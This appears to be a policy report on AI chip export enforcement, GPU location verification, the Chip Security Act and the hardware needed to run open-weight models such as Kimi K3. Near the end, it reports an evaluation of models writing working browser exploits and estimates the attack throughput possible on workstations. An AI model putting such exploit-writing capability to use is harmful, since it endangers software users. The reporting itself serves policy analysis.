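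Total civil penalties are a poor measure of how well BIS is enforcing the chip controls, because one settlement can dominate them. Sheppard Mullin reports more than $258 million in civil penalties for the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. If that figure includes the Applied Materials settlement, all the other cases together brought in only about $6 million.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. That may be true of agents who investigate large manufacturers, which can pay and want to keep exporting. But a shell company may have no money left to collect, so judging agents by the fines they bring in would draw them away from smugglers.

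Higher penalties also do little to help a small distributor comply with rules it doesn't understand. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Sheppard Mullin found nothing in BIS's budget statement about better guidance.

Time limits also constrain enforcement, because investigators often discover diversion late. The government has five years to bring a case, so in October 2027 it will start losing the ability to punish the oldest violations of the October 2022 chip controls. David Peters, the BIS assistant secretary, has supported extending the limit to ten years.

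### Private auditors and paid informants

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could carry out most of the checks in the first table. BIS would then need fewer staff and could concentrate on suspicious results. No such system exists yet, though Grunewald and Onni Aarne set out a detailed proposal in March 2026.

An auditor paid by the company it inspects may be lenient to keep the client. Super Micro's manager in Taiwan allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to visit Company-1. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself and repeating some of the inspections.

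Informants can reveal what an inspection cannot, such as who the real buyer is. BIS received tips about both the planned sale through Thailand and the GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal to urge BIS to pay for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The 2027 spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would let BIS pay informants awards from its funds.

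Informants have less incentive to come forward when the government is merely allowed to pay an award than when it promises them a share of the fine. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed giving them 10% to 30% of the fine. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million, enough to tempt a well-paid executive. Rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and BIS already has more leads than it can follow up.

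### Did Nvidia and the Commerce Department miss the warnings?

In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties in Congress questioned Nvidia's leaders about chips reaching China. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the government as well as the company. She said a main question was "why our government let him do that", meaning Huang's pursuit of profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

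BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 17 months after US officials inspected it. Before the listing, Kessler had attributed the limits of enforcement in general to a shortage of staff. Investigators may also delay a listing to avoid alerting suspects. But BIS can list a company without proof of a crime, and the first Super Micro indictment had been public since March 2026.

The House committees interviewed Huang for 12 hours on 1 December. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". Mast said those answers, if truthful, showed "willful blindness" (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said Nvidia "does not take national security considerations seriously".

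Huang said in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". He added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them or would do so. That defence is incomplete because deliberate ignorance also counts as "knowledge" under the EAR. Mast's accusation is close to that legal test, but it is a politician's opinion, and no prosecutor has accused Nvidia. One senior House Republican said that in the interview Huang "recanted" his position that there had been little or no smuggling.

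The day before the interview, Nvidia announced that it had created the post of chief compliance officer and would continue its own inspections at customers' sites. It will also require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products. The tool covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. At $23,000 each, they would be worth about $2.3 billion, little more than 1% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales.

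Nvidia's new compliance officer will report to Huang, the chief executive, and the board. Nvidia had earlier planned for the officer to report through a committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), and did not explain the change. One governance adviser quoted in the article called a dual reporting line normal and said the important question was who could hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. The arrangement is awkward because Huang had a personal relationship with an executive of the customer under investigation.

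The White House's support for Huang raises a similar concern about the government. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had received guidance from the White House about the testimony. BIS, which would have to investigate any violation by Nvidia, answers to the same administration.

### What other governments can enforce

BIS agents have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent to inspect a site. But under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which removes some licence exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Local police and customs officers can do more, but only if someone has broken local law.

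Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act mainly covers goods on internationally agreed lists, but the United States imposed its AI chip controls on its own, so Singapore has relied on fraud law, under which a false representation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A buyer who told suppliers and customs the truth and then re-exported the servers might break only American law.

Malaysia's permit requirement under its Strategic Trade Act lets customs officers stop a shipment that has no permit, even if its papers are accurate. Companies must notify the authorities 30 days before exporting. The requirement does not apply to a data centre that keeps its GPUs in Malaysia and rents them to Chinese customers.

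Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-technology goods, and unauthorised exports to restricted destinations can lead to up to five years in prison. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to the list of companies that exporters need permission to supply. Because so many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, its customs officers can intervene earlier than those in Malaysia or Singapore, but they still have to notice that a shipment declared for Malaysia is really going to China.

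The differences also affect whether suspects face an American court. Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes under both legal systems, so Singapore would be unlikely to extradite someone for a re-export that broke no Singaporean law. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. Chang, the former manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, remains a fugitive.

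## Can a chip prove where it is?

A data-centre GPU that is switched on and connected to a network can give good evidence that it is within a certain distance of a known server. BIS officials abroad can visit only a limited number of data centres, whereas an automated system could check every connected GPU in a country several times a day. In December 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which could make such checks compulsory for exported chips.

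### How the timing works

Each advanced Nvidia GPU contains a private key, which is a secret number. The GPU signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. This way of proving identity is called attestation. Nvidia's customers already use it to confirm that a GPU is real before trusting it with confidential data.

In a location check, a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known site, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Each check uses a new number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

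Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go out and back. This puts a limit on how far away the GPU can be:

Maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per ms

If the reply takes 2 ms, the GPU is at most 200 km away, and if it takes 20 ms, at most 2,000 km. A more cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives limits of 300 km and 3,000 km.

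Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 ms, the GPU must be in Singapore, Malaysia or a nearby part of Indonesia. A 20 ms reply shows only that it is within 2,000 km, a circle that also covers Thailand and most of Vietnam and just reaches the Chinese island of Hainan.

If a second landmark, in Jakarta, gets a reply in 24 ms, the GPU is within 2,400 km of Jakarta. All of China is farther away than that. The Jakarta circle includes part of north-western Australia, but the Singapore circle does not. The GPU has to be inside both circles, so it cannot be in China or mainland Australia.

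A slow reply does not prove that a GPU is far away, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to compute a signature all add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the GPU's maximum possible distance. To rule out China, a landmark must receive the reply in less time than light would take to reach the Chinese border and return. From Singapore that is just under 20 ms, which a data centre in Johor should easily meet. If a data centre is 50 km from the border, even a landmark in the same building would need a reply within half a millisecond.

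*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that delay checks are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. But GPS signals often do not reach GPUs inside a data centre, and they are easier to fake. Export enforcement also rarely requires an exact address. Brass and Aarne say that finding a chip that could be anywhere still involves unsolved problems, but they think a way to show that a chip is not in a restricted country is worth adding as soon as possible.

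### The prototype and the cost

Engineers have already made a prototype location check work on Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary". The prototype shows that a chip can perform location checks even if it wasn't designed for them. But it provides little evidence of how reliably the checks would work across millions of chips, or against owners trying to defeat them.

Related methods are in commercial use. Companies time signals between servers to confirm that data are stored in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which cites Reuters. Alphabet's task is easier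 because it owns the chips and runs the buildings.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same researchers for a higher estimate of under $1 million for the chips' firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and whoever runs the system could rent them from cloud companies. With 500 landmarks, the yearly cost in the higher estimate would be $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark.

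Even at $12.5 million, the system would cost only as much as about 44 GPU servers at $281,000 each, so its cost is a weak objection. But the estimates do not include the cost of investigators to follow up suspicious results.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software that lets customers monitor how their GPUs perform at different sites. It estimates a GPU's location from the delay in messages between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. The location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, so it would not initially cover the A100s, H100s and H200s involved in most of the prosecutions. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it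 could prevent smuggling.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking software was optional at launch, so smugglers had no reason to install it. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require it at foreign neoclouds therefore matters more than the launch did. But at the time of that decision, the software covered fewer GPUs than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported.

The requirement also leaves the results with a company that could lose a customer if it acted on them. BIS could deal with this conflict of interest by receiving the results directly or having an auditor check them.

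### What the checks miss

A GPU that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method would miss any diversion between export and installation. If nobody switched on Company-1's servers before they allegedly went to China, no landmark could have received a response from them.

Brass and Aarne count a chip as suspicious if it never reports its location or stops reporting it. Officials can notice this only if they have a registry of chips and their owners, which BIS lacks, and if owners have to keep their chips reporting. Under those conditions, if only 1,900 of a site's 2,000 registered GPUs report, the owner has 100 to explain, and nobody has to work out how large a sample to inspect.

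Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first, then confirm the result by requesting attestation from a running chip. The replicas in the Super Micro case could not have signed a response to such a request. This method would help even where the data centre is too isolated for outside landmarks to reach it.

Many of the chips that don't respond to location checks would not have been diverted. A data centre may be waiting for electricity or keeping some GPUs as spares. None of the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would respond either, although their location is known.

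When a GPU does respond, the result is only as reliable as the key, the landmarks and the network path between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting the private key as the main security problem. The signature proves that the key was used in the exchange, but not that it is still inside the right chip. Nvidia places the key directly on the silicon, where it is very small and hard to remove, according to an engineer quoted by AI Frontiers.

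Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. To replace stored keys, it would need to remain that accurate across very large numbers of similar chips, and as those chips age.

Researchers disagree about how easily a determined opponent could defeat delay checks. Avellar and Grunewald give the checks the same "high" rating as on-site inspections. Brass and Aarne expect them to deter most people from trying to cheat, but think they are vulnerable to opponents with moderate or advanced technical skills. Their more cautious view seems right for a state-backed buyer. But the schemes in the court cases mostly relied on false paperwork and new labels, which would not help anyone produce a valid signature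 from the right place.

### Trackers inside shipments

Unlike a delay check, a tracking device hidden in a shipment works while the chips are in transit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the practice. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

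Officials have not published how many trackers they have used or how many seizures resulted. The trackers were reportedly used to build cases against people and companies already under suspicion, so the programme may be small.

Reuters also reported that court papers in the ALX case quoted a message warning someone to check servers for trackers, so some suspects evidently expected them. This suggests that the risk of being tracked has some deterrent effect, though it did not stop the alleged exports.

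A tracker can show that a crate reached a warehouse in Shenzhen, but investigators may need other evidence to prove which GPUs it contained. Attestation identifies the chip itself. Trackers also run out of power, so they are little use for checking a data centre two years after delivery. Delay checks can continue as long as the GPUs are running and their owner keeps them connected.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

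Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Six days later, eight House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require companies to add location technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan added support for the idea that July, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

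The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

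A delay check is one way to meet that definition, but the text also allows periodic on-site audits or inventories, and the department would choose what to require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents this flexibility as an advantage for data centres that stay offline for security reasons. The department could also comply with the Act without making any GPU report its location.

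Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because "periodic" visits give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The alleged relabelling in the Super Micro case supports this concern. The department could still require surprise visits, though, because the word "periodic" does not rule them out.

A larger gap is sales within the United States. The March text applies the requirement to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, but in four of the five American cases described earlier, the first sale was to a US company. A smuggler who hides an export will not add the mechanism, so those GPUs would have it only if manufacturers built it into every chip, including those for American customers. The March wording also would not clearly cover GPUs that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

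By December 2026 the bill had a good chance of becoming law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

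*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill's text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. Negotiators softened one of the other chip bills, so the tracking provisions may also differ from the March version. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

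### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed computer chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of his MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

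Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's own product supports it. Nvidia sells software that estimates a GPU's location, so it would be hard for Nvidia to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. The association's claim that the technology is untested is stronger, because Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in service, while export enforcement has to deal with people who don't want to use it.

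Trade groups also want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this demand a "Catch-22" because nobody can provide that proof without first deploying the technology. A limited trial would avoid the problem, and Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds may serve as one if the company publishes the results.

### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

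A location check only provides information, and the GPU keeps working whatever the result. Stopping or slowing the GPU requires a separate mechanism that responds to a failed check or an order. Engineers call this mechanism geofencing or region locking when it depends on location, and critics call any remote shut-off a kill switch. Some printers use region locking to reject cartridges sold in another region.

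If the landmarks fail for a day, a reporting system loses a day of readings, but a system that requires GPUs to get regular permission to run could stop thousands that are where they should be, along with any hospital or bank software that depends on them. An attacker who took control of the permission system could do the same deliberately.

Nvidia's public objections focus on this second risk. In an August 2025 statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", the company argued that a built-in shut-off would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock. It did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a service for finding or wiping a lost phone.

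A few days earlier, at the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged hidden functions in the H20. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that the meeting also covered American plans for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden access or shut-off functions, and China published no technical evidence that the H20 contained them. The complaint also fitted Beijing's wider effort to move Chinese companies away from American chips.

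Beijing objected again in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the Act and the two other chip bills to the defence bill. It called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Supporters reply that the Act does not require a shut-off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process or weaken its cybersecurity. The draft also exempted consumer hardware and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that delay checks would reveal nothing about how a customer uses a chip and would not give its exact location.

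The reply is correct about the bill, but foreign buyers may still worry about later legislation. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect.

Location checks and operating licences would share some technology, because both need a reliable way to identify each chip. A company in Malaysia deciding whether to spend $800 million on Nvidia hardware could accept location checks and still reasonably fear that a future American government would use them to switch off its data centre. The bill's sponsors have a reason to take that fear seriously, because the House Rules Committee's draft *Chip Security Act* (2025) says American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide.

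## What hardware does an open-weight model need?

An open-weight model needs hardware with enough memory to hold its parameters. The model's response speed for a single user depends mainly on how fast the hardware can read that memory. A gaming card is enough for a small model, but the largest models need a server with eight of Nvidia's newest GPUs, or several older servers.

Two models show the range of sizes in late 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has 27 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model. Moonshot published its weights in early November, so most speed tests still use Kimi K3, the same-sized predecessor from July.

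### Memory for the weights

The memory a model's weights take up is:

Memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers traditionally store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the parameters to fit in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B take 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. Actual files are somewhat larger because they also store a scaling factor for each group of rounded numbers and keep some sensitive layers at more bits. The software also needs memory for the text it is processing. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized models, therefore recommends 16 to 19 GB.

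Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router chooses 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses 104 billion parameters per token, less than 4% of the total. But the router may choose different experts for the next token, so the hardware has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters.

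| | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits | 54, 27 and 13.5 GB | 5,600, 2,800 and 1,400 GB |
| Read per token at 16, 8 and 4 bits | 54, 27 and 13.5 GB | 208, 104 and 52 GB |

Moonshot seems to have quantized only the experts in the published version of Kimi K3, which takes about 1,560 GB. Based on the model's dimensions, the experts contain about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits each, including the scaling factors. The model uses about 55 billion other parameters for every token, and these would add 111 GB at 16 bits, for a total of 1,557 GB. If only the experts are quantized, the hardware reads about 137 GB per token (26 GB of experts and 111 GB of everything else) rather than 52 GB.

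### Speed for one user

To produce a token, the hardware has to read every parameter that the token uses. For one user, this sets an upper limit:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

An RTX 5090 gaming card can read 1,792 GB/s from memory. Qwen3.8-27B's weights take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so the card can produce at most 1,792 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 133 tokens per second with that model. The table gives the limit for each machine whose memory can hold the weights.

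| Hardware | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Qwen3.8-27B at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Kimi K3 at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 | 64,000 | 1,185; 2,370; 4,741 | Too big; too big; 1,231 |
| Server with eight H200s | 1,128 | 38,400 | 711; 1,422; 2,844 | Too big at all three |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | 1,792 | Too big; 66; 133 | Too big at all three |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra | 512 | 819 | 15; 30; 61 | Too big at all three |
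| Server processor with 3 TB of memory | 3,072 | 576 | 11; 21; 43 | Too big; 6; 11 |

The Mac Studio is a workstation whose processor and GPU share one pool of memory. The server processor in the table has twelve memory channels, which is typical of recent high-end server processors. Its memory can hold Kimi K3 at 8 bits, which the B300 server's cannot, but is about a hundredth as fast.

Measured speeds are well below these limits. The Turkish AI company OpenZeka got 101 tokens per second from Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300s. The limit at 137 GB per token is 467, so the server reached about 22% of it. The server spends the rest of the time on calculations, exchanging results between GPUs and starting thousands of small operations. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes one such delay in vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM's developers cut a preparation step from 870 microseconds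 to 34, which alone reduced the total delay by 6%.

Older GPUs do much worse. One user reported on Moonshot AI's model page that Kimi K3 produced 16.8 tokens per second on two servers with 16 H200s between them, about 3% of the limit. H200s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they must convert the weights while running, and the two servers also had to exchange data over a network. With vLLM's software, the same machines could not run the model usefully because a loading fault raised memory use from about 98 GB per GPU to 130 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that software also held back the smaller model, and concluded that memory capacity alone could not make up for it.

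Speculative decoding can get around the limit. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. On 16 GB300s, it raised Kimi K3's speed for one user from 118 tokens per second to 370. It works best on predictable text. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass for coding but 2.6 for creative writing.

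### What quantization costs in accuracy

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 usually makes little difference to its answers. Four bits can also work well if the developer rounds the weights during training, which lets the model adapt. Moonshot AI claims in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, its description of an earlier model, that this doubled the model's speed without any loss. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in the same way and published the 4-bit version, so outsiders have no 16-bit original to compare it with.

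Further compression does measurably degrade the model. Unsloth reports the "top-1 accuracy" of its versions of Kimi K3. This appears to be how often the compressed model's first choice of token matches the original's.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Average bits per parameter | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | The reference |
| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | About 90% |
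| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | About 79% |

A 79% match means about one token in five would differ. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym, but one wrong token in a program can stop it from working. In Unsloth's demonstration, the 1-bit version ran on four B200s at 36 tokens per second and did "surprisingly" well at animating an aquarium that cracks and bursts. The demonstration used a single prompt chosen by Unsloth, which makes the compressed files. Compression probably harms small models more. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a hobbyist's test, uses the term "brain damage" for the effect of 1-bit quantization on Qwen3.8-27B.

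Compression changes which diverted servers are useful. Kimi K3 as published does not fit on eight H200s, but the 2-bit version does, with more than 250 GB of memory to spare.

### Gaming cards, workstations and processors

*Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) says that 24 GB of GPU memory is enough to run the model at about 4-bit precision, 48 GB removes most compromises, and 72 GB allows full 16-bit precision. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 24 GB. It does 284 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,272, less than half the 4,800 threshold at which US export controls cover gaming cards. The RTX 5090 is above that threshold.

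The TerminalBytes tester left Qwen3.8-27B running on a Mac Studio for ten days to summarise news feeds and to rename and file scanned documents. The Mac's GPU drew 64 watts while generating text, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. Such work doesn't need a data centre, and export controls have almost no effect on it.

Much larger models can run mainly from ordinary memory. BestHub's *Exploring Kimi K2.5 Quantized Models* relays Unsloth's guidance that a heavily compressed version of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 produces more than five tokens per second on a computer with 256 GB of ordinary memory and a 16 GB GPU. A server processor with no GPU should manage a similar speed or better, because server memory is several times faster than desktop memory. It would, however, be slow to read long documents.

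Five tokens per second is roughly reading speed, so it is adequate for conversation. It is less suitable for models that reason at length before answering, because the user waits 33 minutes if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

### One user and thousands

A server working for one user wastes most of its computing capacity because it has to read so much data to produce each token. When it works for many users at once, it can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. This helps less with a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' requests need different experts.

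With 64 users and an even spread of work, the share of Kimi K3's experts that at least one user needs is:

1 − (1 − 16/896)⁶⁴ ≈ 68%

Each pass therefore reads about 990 GB of experts and 111 GB of other parameters, eight times as much as for one user, but it produces 64 tokens instead of one. A server with eight B300s can do at most 58 such passes per second, which limits each user to 58 tokens per second. OpenZeka measured 27 tokens per second for each user, or about 1,730 for all 64 together, which is 17 times as many as a single user received alone on the same machine.

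The best server settings depend on the number of users. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, made OpenZeka's server 1.9 times faster for one user but less than half as fast for 64, because checking the guesses takes computing power that other users need. The break-even point was about 16 users.

Companies that serve thousands of people spread the experts over many GPUs. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, a test of AI agents writing code, each B300 processed 6,083 tokens per second while each user got 50 tokens per second. The B300's rate is about 28 times OpenZeka's total per GPU. Much of the difference is probably due to how tokens were counted, since coding agents read far more text than they write and the B300 figure may include the text they read. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that, in the same test, a GB300 in a 72-GPU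 rack processed 8,047 tokens per second and AMD's MI355X processed 1,622. The cost per million tokens ranged from $0.08 on the GB300 to $0.26 on the MI355X.

### Why long agent tasks need more

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and each step usually adds to a record of instructions, files and results. To avoid reprocessing the whole record at every step, the software stores intermediate calculations in a cache in GPU memory. The cache grows with the record, and each user needs a separate one.

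On the 16 H200s, the weights left room for a cache of about 309,000 tokens. Kimi K3 can handle about a million tokens, so the two servers could not run one task of the maximum length. Three agents with 100,000 tokens each would nearly fill the cache, and 54 users sharing it equally would get about 5,700 tokens each. A server with eight B300s has room for at most about 3.6 million tokens at the same rate, enough for 36 of these agents.

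These figures would be worse without a recent design change. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a record that grows with the text, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces some of the 24 with a less demanding kind, according to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

If the cache runs out of room, the server must discard part of it and reprocess that text later. Processing a prompt depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth, which puts workstations at a disadvantage. The software company MindStudio reports that linked Mac Studios processed prompts for Kimi K3 at 238 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100,000-token prompt takes seven minutes.

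The Mac Studios took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service finished in 15 minutes. The cloud service used different models, so hardware may not explain the whole difference.

### Pooling several small machines

Several machines can together hold a model that is too big for any one of them. The simplest arrangement gives each machine some of the layers. Each token passes through the machines in turn, so the links between them carry little data. But with one user, only one machine works at a time, so four machines have four times the memory of one but generate tokens no faster.

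The alternative is to split every layer across the machines, as the GPUs inside a server do, so that they all read their share of the weights at once. The machines must then exchange data twice per layer, which for Kimi K3 means 186 exchanges per token. Each message is about 14 KB, so the delay on each exchange matters more than how much data the link can carry. If each exchange takes 0.3 milliseconds over an ordinary network, all 186 take 56 milliseconds, which limits the group to 18 tokens per second however fast its memory is. If a better link cuts each exchange to 0.05 milliseconds, the total falls to 9 milliseconds.

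The Mac Studios in MindStudio's account split the layers this way, with a direct cable between every pair of machines, and produced 14.7 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth alone would limit four M3 Ultras holding Kimi K3 as published to 24 tokens per second. A group like that would therefore reach about 60% of its limit, compared with 22% for the B300 server. The share is higher because fixed delays matter less when reading memory already takes a long time. This method works only with two, four or eight machines, since the layers must divide evenly.

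In December 2025 the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on four Mac Studios at about 28 tokens per second. According to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*, the four machines drew less than 500 watts in total, about a twentieth of what an eight-GPU H100 server needs.

### What limits on hardware can achieve

Nobody can take back published weights. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 has a file that works without an internet connection and without Moonshot's consent. A government can order websites to remove a model or forbid companies to offer it, but copies people have already downloaded still run. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By then, the best open models were about four months behind the best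 closed ones.

Limits on hardware still affect speed, cost and the number of people a model can serve. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power. Publishing the weights allowed companies with spare GPUs to serve the customers that Moonshot could not.

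A service with a million customers, 1% of them active at any moment, would need about 157 servers like OpenZeka's, or 1,256 GPUs. An organisation running Kimi K3 for its own staff needs one B300 server or two H200 servers. Two servers at $281,000 each would cost $562,000, and a purchase that small would be easy to miss among legal sales.

Someone who cannot get one such server can buy workstations, but each token will cost more. MindStudio puts the price of each Mac Studio at about $16,000. Four running constantly for three years, together generating 14.7 tokens per second, would produce 1.4 billion tokens at a hardware cost of $46 per million. A B300 server bought for $500,000 and serving 64 users would produce 163 billion tokens in the same time, at about $3 per million.

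This difference matters for dangerous uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The previous best open model scored 24%. In a longer attack scenario, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards, succeeded six or seven times.

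Suppose each attempt at such an attack takes a million output tokens. The four Mac Studios could make one attempt in 19 hours, so a lack of data-centre GPUs would hardly protect a single target from a patient attacker. A thousand attempts would take the Mac Studios more than two years, whereas the B300 server could finish in a week.

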